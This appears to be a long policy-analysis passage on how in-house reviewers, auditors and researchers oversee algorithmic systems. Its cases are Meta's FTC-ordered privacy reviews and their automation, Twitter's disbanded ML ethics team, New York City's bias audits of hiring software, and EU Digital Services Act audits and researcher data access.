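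Most of the teenagers in Solyst and colleagues' workshop thought that reports should go to the developers, who could fix the faults. Some suggested ranking the reports by harm or letting the public vote on them. One doubted that companies would deal with the reports, because "they just want money". Solyst and colleagues also mention a successful protest in Britain in 2020. Young people demonstrated against a grading algorithm that had disproportionately penalised poorer students, and the government stopped using it.

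## In-house reviewers at Meta and Twitter

Users who report a fault need somebody inside the company to act on it. In-house reviewers can do this, and can object before a launch, when users have nothing to test yet. Many of them are lawyers, policy specialists and compliance staff. They see plans and data that outsiders don't, but they work for the company whose products they question. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, automated much of its review in 2025 and cut reviewers' jobs. Twitter dismissed its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022.

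### The review that Meta must carry out

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused Facebook (now Meta) of breaking a 2012 privacy order. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept new duties. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before the company introduces or changes any product, service or practice. The review must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards, and whether users have had enough notice and, if necessary, given consent. The company must record whether it approved the project, approved it with conditions or rejected it.

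Riskier projects, such as those aimed at minors or using health or biometric data, need a written report. It must list any safeguards the company knew about but didn't use, with the reason for each. This gives reviewers who can't read code an explanation of engineering choices that they can question. Every quarter, compliance officers must send these reports to an outside assessor and summarise them for the chief executive.

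Facebook's *Our Privacy Progress and the Path Ahead* (2021) describes a privacy programme run by engineering, legal, policy, compliance and product staff. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, the company saw itself as having three lines of defence. The first was the product teams, the second was the legal, policy and privacy staff who set standards and oversaw the product teams, and the third was the assessor. The second line could delay projects. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) says that a privacy review delayed the company's grants to small European businesses until it had validated safeguards for the applicants' data.

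The order covers only part of what Meta's reviewers came to examine. It defines "integrity" as protecting information from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification, whereas Meta's integrity reviews cover dangers such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. The order therefore requires Meta to check whether a new feature exposes users' data, but not whether it helps a false rumour to spread.

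### Questionnaires and job cuts

Meta's second line of defence, its privacy teams, lost power in early 2025. Huang's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* reported that these teams would have less authority to delay launches and that product teams would decide which privacy risks were acceptable.

In May, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, citing internal documents obtained by the American broadcaster NPR. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met these requirements and launch. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. Previously, risk assessors had to approve updates before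 they went out to billions of users. Meta was also considering automated reviews of AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with its Irish headquarters.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said staff had written down their answers to recurring questions, such as when a product must delete data, and software would apply those answers. Anything the software flagged or the rules did not cover would go to a person.

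Both accounts could be accurate, since a person may have written the rule that the software applies to a project nobody looks at. It matters more who decides that a project is routine, and according to NPR's documents, that is mostly the product team. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. Meta does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch. Its audits may catch wrong answers on the questionnaire, but they are less likely to catch a danger the questionnaire doesn't mention.

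The job cuts followed in October. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports that Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy, told staff that automation meant "we don't need as many roles in some areas". Insiders told the New York Times that most of those dismissed had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025). Nobody has published the total number of reviewers, so the share who lost their jobs is unknown.

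By March 2026 Meta had turned its privacy review into a wider "Risk Review" centred on AI. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes software that fills in documents, scans proposals and code for problems, and in most cases does "a first pass". Experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases, while manual processes are meant to be "the fallback". Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, and if the number were 20,000, automating 90% would leave 2,000 for people. Protti calls the results clear but gives no error rates and doesn't say how many projects a person examines. In April, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported about 8,000 further job cuts across the company, which don't by themselves show that risk review was reduced again.

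### The case for less central review

Central review can be slow and formulaic. Protti says that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. A lawyer who reads such a form has only the engineer's account, which may leave out data the feature uses. Software that checks code as engineers write it could find an undeclared use of data long before a committee met, and would apply the same rule to every team.

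The first outside assessment gave some support to this approach. Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) lists the recommended improvements, including more consistent processes and greater use of technology. But the assessor also wanted the privacy organisation to be a more effective independent overseer. Meta has clearly pursued the technology, but the changes Huang reported seem to have weakened the overseers.

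Some people outside Meta also see advantages in automation. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that humans "can only do so much in a period of time", though she wanted people to check the software. Radical Compliance suggests that a company that grew chaotically in the early 2020s may have improved its processes until it needed fewer people. A co-founder of Transcend, which sells privacy software, claimed in Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* that good AI can match or outperform human reviewers. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for questions with settled answers.

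*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by the American privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that risk assessment needs expertise from several disciplines and that AI cannot judge risks that are partly social. It cites the sexual conversations that Meta's chatbots had with minors as an example of the company's flawed policies. However, this example also shows that human reviewers from several professions can approve a terrible policy. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved guidelines that allowed chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children.

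### What Twitter's ethics team published

Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, led by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, was made up mostly of engineers, researchers and data scientists. It worked with other departments, including trust and safety. Because most of the team was technical, its history is a useful test of whether technical skill protects in-house critics.

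One of its first projects followed complaints from users in 2020 that the software that cropped pictures in their feeds seemed to prefer white faces. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, gave the algorithm pairs of faces from different groups and recorded which one it favoured. Its choices differed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people over black people, and by 8% in favour of women over men. These gaps were modest, but the researchers argued that statistics could not capture the whole harm, because the software also took away people's choice about how to present themselves. Twitter stopped automatically cropping most pictures on phones, and later that year it held the bias bounty.

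In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) studied a more sensitive subject, how Twitter's ranking algorithm affected the reach of political content. Twitter had randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed, so the researchers could compare them with users who had the ranked feed. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranking amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left, but the researchers could not say why. Outsiders could not have run this experiment, because only the company could assign users to different feeds.

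About a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, the company dismissed roughly half of its staff, including the ethics team. The team's members had technical skills that reviewers from other professions often lack. They had found real problems, changed a product and published work that embarrassed the company, but neither their skills nor their record protected their jobs under the new owner.

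### Influence without formal power

Two interview studies of ethics staff help explain why such teams were fragile. *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), which Chowdhury co-wrote with Rakova, Yang and Cramer, drew on interviews with 26 practitioners. It found that companies often acted only under outside pressure, while their incentives rewarded other work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) drew on interviews with 25 technology workers. It found that ethics staff had to persuade product teams that cared most about launches, and that they struggled to express their concerns in the numbers those teams used. Reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built, and people who raised objections took some risk with their careers.

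Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied how different professions collaborate on AI fairness, using interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners. Some participants acted as translators, for example by explaining to engineers what a fairness problem would mean for a particular group of users. When a company provided little time or money for fairness, they added their questions to procedures that colleagues already had to follow, such as privacy assessments, but worried that this compromised the work.

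This tactic depends on a meeting or a document in which somebody can raise an extra question. If a product team gets an instant decision instead, a policy specialist may never hear about the project. But Sherman's account suggests a new source of influence, since a specialist who writes a rule for the software could affect thousands of projects. The specialist would need to turn a judgement into precise instructions and recognise cases that the instructions don't fit. It is unclear from the older interviews how much say non-engineers have over such rules.

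### Which safeguards held

| Safeguard | Meta's reviewers | Twitter's ethics team |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line outside the product team | Present; oversight of product teams reportedly weakened in 2025 | A central team, but no protection from a new owner |
| Power to delay a launch | Present; reduced in 2025 | No known formal power |
| Protected budget | None in the FTC order; more than 100 jobs cut | None; team closed |
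| Access to records | Guaranteed to the outside assessor; no known failure | Extensive, until the dismissals |
| Right to publish | None guaranteed; the assessor's report came out with redactions | Only with the company's agreement, which it gave several times |
| Legal duty to keep the function | For privacy review only; still in force, but with fewer staff | None |
| Whistleblower protection | General laws, and a right to speak to the FTC | General laws |

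Under the order, Meta can remove its designated compliance officers only if a committee of independent directors agrees. One of those officers must be the chief privacy officer for product, which is Protti's role. The order therefore protected the executive who announced the job cuts but not the people who lost their jobs, and it does little to protect the budget for the remaining staff.

Access to records is better protected. The assessor can't rely mainly on what managers say, must receive all relevant material that isn't legally privileged, and meets the directors' committee every quarter without managers present. Meta chooses the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must approve. These are strong rights for an outside auditor, but a policy specialist in a product meeting doesn't have them.

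Publication is more restricted. The first assessor praised the programme's design but found "gaps and weaknesses" that required substantial further work. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a public copy in which several paragraphs listing the evidence were blacked out, so readers could see the conclusion but not judge how the assessor had reached it. Facebook said the redactions protected confidential commercial information and that the FTC had decided on them with the company's input.

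Meta is still legally required to review launches, but the FTC order does not require a person to carry out the reviews, and it sets no minimum number of staff. It mentions "manual reviews" only as a way to monitor outside companies that receive users' data. It also requires Meta to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods", which Meta could cite in defence of automation. Bloomberg Government notes that there is little precedent for how regulators treat automated tools used under such orders. A letter on Capitol Releases, a site that collects senators' statements, accuses Meta of drastically cutting its safety staff, including for reviews that the FTC requires, but it does not establish that Meta has broken the order.

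Enforcement is also uncertain. In 2023, the FTC alleged that Meta had repeatedly violated the order and proposed stricter review of launches, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Meta disputes the agency's authority and argues that only a federal court has jurisdiction over the settlement, as Law360 reports in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Twitter, now called X, has its own FTC order from 2022, which covers privacy and security and did not require an ethics team. X has asked the agency to end its duties under that order. Three senators urged the FTC to refuse, as described in *Markey, Blumenthal, Wyden Demand FTC Reject X’s Frivolous Petition* (2026), from Senator Markey's office.

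### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Reviewers who are overruled inside the company can report their concerns to outsiders, but often at high personal risk. Two former Meta employees spoke to Allyn and Bond anonymously because they feared retaliation. The FTC order requires Meta to let the agency interview any employee who agrees, but no clause bars Meta from punishing that person afterwards. In 2025, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley wrote to Meta about a whistleblower's allegation that WhatsApp had failed to protect user data, possibly in breach of the order. Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta that September, alleging that it had retaliated against him for reporting security failures. Meta rejected his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

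California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These provisions don't cover contractors or employees with other jobs, even if they discover the same danger. Most harms in Meta's reviews, such as a feature that exposes teenagers' data, would fall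 far below the threshold for catastrophic risk.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including data protection and consumer protection. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers can report internally or go straight to an authority. They can go public if earlier reports have produced no suitable action, or in some urgent or risky situations. But the directive only protects people with a connection through work, so it does not cover an ordinary user or a benefit claimant who finds a fault. It also generally requires a suspected breach of law, or conduct that defeats the purpose of the law.

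Neither SB 53 nor the directive would normally protect a policy specialist who discloses a concern that a lawful new feature will make teenagers miserable. If the feature instead used the teenagers' data illegally, the directive would protect a specialist in Dublin, and California's older general whistleblower law could protect one in Menlo Park. Reviewers who want legal protection therefore need to know, before they speak, which of their concerns describe a breach of law and who they can report it to.

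## New York City's audits of hiring software

Meta's reviewers lost influence partly because the company decided how to carry out the reviews that the FTC required. New York City tried to secure a role for outside reviewers through Local Law 144, which it began to enforce on July 5, 2023. The law bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. No earlier law anywhere had required such audits of commercial software. Local Law 144 restricts whom the auditor may work for, but it doesn't require the auditor to have any particular skill.

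### Tools, audits and auditors

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to assess applicants for a job or promotion, whether in screening or in the final decision, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It doesn't cover searching a résumé bank for people who haven't applied.

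The software must also replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, to cover only cases where an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other evidence. An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% would therefore seem to be exempt, but one that used the same software with the weights reversed would not.

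The auditor must calculate how applicants fare by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must then publish a summary with the audit date, the data source, each group's results, and the number of people whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least 10 business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

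Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the software's vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the software, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. Anyone who is independent can do these audits, because the law does not require a licence, a degree or relevant experience, and the department keeps no list of approved auditors. Britain, by contrast, is trying to make AI auditing a profession.

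### The impact ratio

The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose that 200 people from each of two groups apply for a job:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Selected | 90 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 30% |
| Impact ratio | 45 ÷ 45 = 1 | 30 ÷ 45 = 0.67 |

In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 has long been treated as a warning of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. To reach 0.8 in this example, the employer would have had to select 72 people from group B instead of 60.

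Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer that published a ratio of 0.67 would comply and could keep using the software, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

Some software scores applicants and leaves the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) object that the employer's cut-off may not be the median. If groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 from each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning the groups have equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are from group A, the ratio among those interviewed is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

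### Who did the audits

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of whom provided audits or related services under the law. Data science was the most common background, but others had worked in litigation, labour economics, human resources, ethics or occupational psychology. The law required no particular qualification, so auditors could come from many of the professions that advocates of a wider group of auditors want to include, but it required only the same table of ratios from all of them.

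Some interviewees thought auditors should only assess a system, while others also sold advice on fixing it. Two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Groves and colleagues also heard of employers that had used another department as the auditor, which the city's guide seems plainly to rule out.

Auditors often found it harder to get the data than to do the calculation. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor usually controls the software and its records, and the law gives the auditor no right to access either. Confidentiality agreements sometimes blocked access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

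This leaves room for abuse. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city also forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some guessed from people's names. One client with no data on gender assumed that half of its applicants were men.

### Students search for the audits

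Very few employers published audit results at first. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding results from only five companies. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

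The students struggled to recognise audits. Only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audits were in fact audits, although the researchers had told them to include anything plausible. Employers had put the audits in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy policies and diversity statements.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such software, may consider it exempt, or may have put the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it had stopped using its software for jobs in New York. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

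Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors had told the researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Declining could be rational, because the city's fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a low ratio could help applicants or federal regulators bring a more expensive discrimination case.

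### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. A single low ratio among so many could easily be due to chance, especially if the group is small.

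Missing data made the ratios much less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that a group could have had:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

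If another 50 people of unknown race had applied in the earlier example, and all of them belonged to group B, the group's true selection rate would lie between 60 ÷ 250 (24%) and 110 ÷ 250 (44%), and its impact ratio between 0.53 and 0.98. Under the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were distributed among the groups in the same way as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

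The rules permitted some of the problems. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They may combine data from several employers that use the same software, so a reader often can't tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that published it. If there is too little real data, they may use test data, but the city set no standards for it, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator.

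Other problems look more like mistakes. Some selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. More than half of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires. Auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate. Gerchick works for the ACLU, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software, but the team published its data and code so others can check these findings.

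### State auditors check the city's work

The city's own enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found 17 possible violations, though some companies may have had more than one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

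The department relied mainly on complaints, but it received only two in two years, according to the compliance blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer is using. In a statement reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department found it especially hard to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. State auditors called enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

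The department agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. In 2026 the city also passed Local Law 25, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). Illinois took a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human-rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to a legal briefing by Cunningham and Witt (2026).

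### What the calculation leaves out

The city's minimum requirements for an audit do not cover age or disability. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal case over software that allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such a tool could still show normal ratios by race and sex. An employment lawyer would have known that age discrimination is illegal and could have asked for the applicants' ages.

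The effect of hiring software on disabled applicants is harder to express as a ratio, because many applicants don't disclose a disability and different disabilities cause different problems. Some hiring software scores people on the sound of their voice. A disability advocate could ask what happens to an applicant who stammers, and arrange for people with speech impairments to try the software. A few such tests could reveal a serious barrier, but they wouldn't show how common it is.

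The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software can identify good employees. A lottery would produce ratios close to 1 for large groups, and so might a tool that scored everyone equally badly. Consumer Reports mentions a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. A recruiter would notice that error immediately. But the recruiter would need a statistician or an occupational psychologist to test whether scores predict performance, by comparing them with the later work of the people hired.

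Applicants could have said whether the published information helped them. The law depends on applicants being able to read an audit and decide whether to apply, but Wright and colleagues found no report that explained enough to guide that decision. The notice must tell people how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as those on disability, but the law does not entitle everyone else to a human review. The law also does not require employers to publish the selection rates of human recruiters, so an applicant who avoids the software might face a more biased person instead.

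Some practitioners who audit under the law want broader audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes criteria that go beyond the required calculation.

### The argument for a simple calculation

A narrow audit has advantages. Every auditor uses the same formula, so employers gain less by looking for a lenient one. The calculation is cheap enough for small employers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their audit firm built to automate it. A reporter with a calculator can check the published table. Gerchick and colleagues could find mistakes and compare 116 audits because the law required numbers rather than written discussions of fairness.

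The simple arithmetic also makes it easier to defend not requiring auditors to hold a qualification. Even a limited audit may change what a company does. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the process led clients to think about responsible AI for the first time, and another found that clients who had been "frugal" with data became more open once the first results indicated a problem.

However, two honest auditors can get different ratios for the same software if one uses a single employer's records and the other combines records from ten. A second auditor could reliably reproduce the first one's result only if the rules specified the time period, the employers and how to treat applicants whose race or sex is unknown. Judging whether those choices are fair takes more skill than calculating the ratios.

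### Would different auditors have helped?

Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applied to them explains the small number of audits better than auditors' lack of skill does. Even a team of lawyers, recruiters and disability advocates could not have examined software that an employer never submitted. The replies to Wright and colleagues support this explanation, as does employers' ability to exempt a tool by giving its score less weight. It would also explain why most published audits show good results, if employers with bad results were more likely to decide that they were exempt.

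But employers' freedom doesn't explain the random test data or the faulty tables in audits that they did publish. Better-qualified auditors might have avoided some of these flaws, though a qualification would not have given them access to a vendor's records. Employers' freedom also doesn't fully explain why the city found one problem and the state found 17. Both examined the same companies under the same law, so the difference must come from how they investigated or how they interpreted what they found. The comparison supports having a second, independent reviewer, but it doesn't show that the reviewer should come from any particular profession.

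People without engineering skills could have helped most while the city was writing the rules, and some tried to. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes two drafts and two public hearings. Groves and colleagues, some of whom had submitted comments themselves, analysed the 46 comments on the final draft. Thirteen came from civil society groups, but labour organisations were poorly represented, and few comments discussed in detail how the rules would affect applicants.

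Civil society groups repeatedly asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Software companies wanted to keep it, and the department left it in the final rule. In April 2023, after the rule's adoption and three months before enforcement began, the employment lawyers Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) also wrote in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that the definition appeared to let employers use some tools without an audit.

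## Audit firms, researchers and journalists under the EU's Digital Services Act

Unlike New York's hiring law, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires auditors of the largest online platforms to have relevant expertise and requires the platforms to give them the data they need. The DSA also entitles some researchers to data from platforms that have not hired them and may not want to be studied.

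These rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X are among them. Each must identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine companies that fail to meet them.

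### An audit by a firm the platform pays

Article 37 of the DSA requires each of these platforms to hire an outside firm every year to check its compliance. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a compliance company's copy of the relevant part of the Act, sets out the conditions the firm must meet. The firm must have no conflicts of interest, and must not sell the platform certain other services in the year before or after the audit. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It must also have proven technical competence, expertise in risk management and a record of professional ethics.

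The expertise for an audit can come from several organisations. Under the EU's detailed audit rules (EUR-Lex), a platform can hire several auditors, and an auditor can subcontract work that requires special knowledge, for example of algorithms or risks to fundamental rights. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the participants can pool their expertise but must each meet the independence conditions. A human-rights organisation that meets these conditions could therefore take part in an audit.

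Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The exceptions were X, which chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia, which chose the specialist firm Holistic AI. Zornetta notes that many of the accounting firms already had business relationships with the platforms, and questions whether the firms knew enough about content moderation.

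For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor makes recommendations, the platform has a month to respond. It can reject them, but it must explain why and describe any other steps it will take.

### Little legal reasoning and little testing

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that they contained very little legal interpretation by the auditors. EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so the firm relied on Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. The audit usefully made this definition public, but EY did not say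 whether it was strict enough.

This reluctance can hide problems. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after a user chose it, but EY didn't mention the problem. An ordinary user could have noticed it, and a lawyer could have argued that a setting that doesn't last fails to meet the DSA's requirement.

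The accounting firms also skipped duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Both lists included the duty to give researchers access to public data. EY argued that the Commission might have significant evidence that the auditor had not seen. That is possible, but Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason. FTI, by contrast, reached conclusions about X on matters that the Commission was investigating.

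The technical work was also thin. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors had checked the same duties on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube separated minors from adults, but it published no accuracy figures. For Facebook, EY accepted users' stated ages, so a child who claimed to be an adult would count as one.

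KPMG was more candid about TikTok, saying it could not get enough evidence that the controls over recommendations had worked throughout the audit period. It gave TikTok a negative conclusion, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admit the limits of their evidence reach more negative conclusions than those who make unsupported claims. Four reports are too few to establish a general rule, but a platform that noticed this pattern would have little reason to want a candid auditor.

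Solarova and colleagues recommend testing platforms with simulated users. Auditors could, for instance, create accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds and adults with the same interests, then compare the advertisements each account receives. The reporters who altered one trait at a time in Rotterdam's records used similar logic. Solarova and colleagues specialise in this kind of testing, and they saw only the public versions of the audit reports, so the confidential versions may describe more testing. However, EY expressly gives no opinion in its YouTube report on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte.

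The audits were still useful. Zornetta found that they had identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency disclosures. Checking published figures against internal records is ordinary work for an accounting firm, and a campaign group without access to those records couldn't have done it. The firms' assignment was also difficult, because the law required "reasonable assurance" but the Commission gave them no benchmarks. Reasonable assurance means that an auditor must be confident enough to state that a platform complies, not merely that it found no sign of a breach.

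### X replaces its auditor

FTI was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on a platform's management of systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X refused to make the changes FTI recommended, arguing that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with the auditor.

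For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. The DSA allows platforms to change auditors. AliExpress also did so, while the other 17 platforms kept theirs. Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture", in which auditors become too dependent on the companies they examine. X's motives are unknown, but other audit firms can see that the auditor most critical of its client lost the work.

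An auditor that is willing to criticise its client may still miss faults. According to Zornetta, FTI found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had reached the opposite preliminary view.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round of audits, which included 23 services. The share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, and X received none. Platforms may have improved, but these percentages seem to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. No auditor gave a negative opinion on data access for researchers. KPMG, which performs such audits itself, acknowledges that limited testing and continuing investigations constrained this result. By October 2025, however, the Commission had issued preliminary findings that X, Meta and TikTok were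 failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

### What vetted researchers can request

Under Article 40 of the DSA, people whom the platform does not pay can get access to its data. One route covers data that only the platform can see, and the other covers data that anyone can see on its website or app.

| | Non-public data | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation | Researchers with or without such an affiliation |
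| Where they apply | A national regulator | The platform |
| Independence | No commercial interests; disclosed funding | The same |
| Purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU or efforts to reduce them | Studying systemic risks in the EU |
| Publication | Results must be free to the public | No such condition |
| If the platform objects | The regulator decides | Researchers can complain to a regulator or the Commission |

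Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' non-public data since October 29, 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) came into force. Those who pass the checks become "vetted researchers", but only for the project described in their application. They can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its main EU base decides. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

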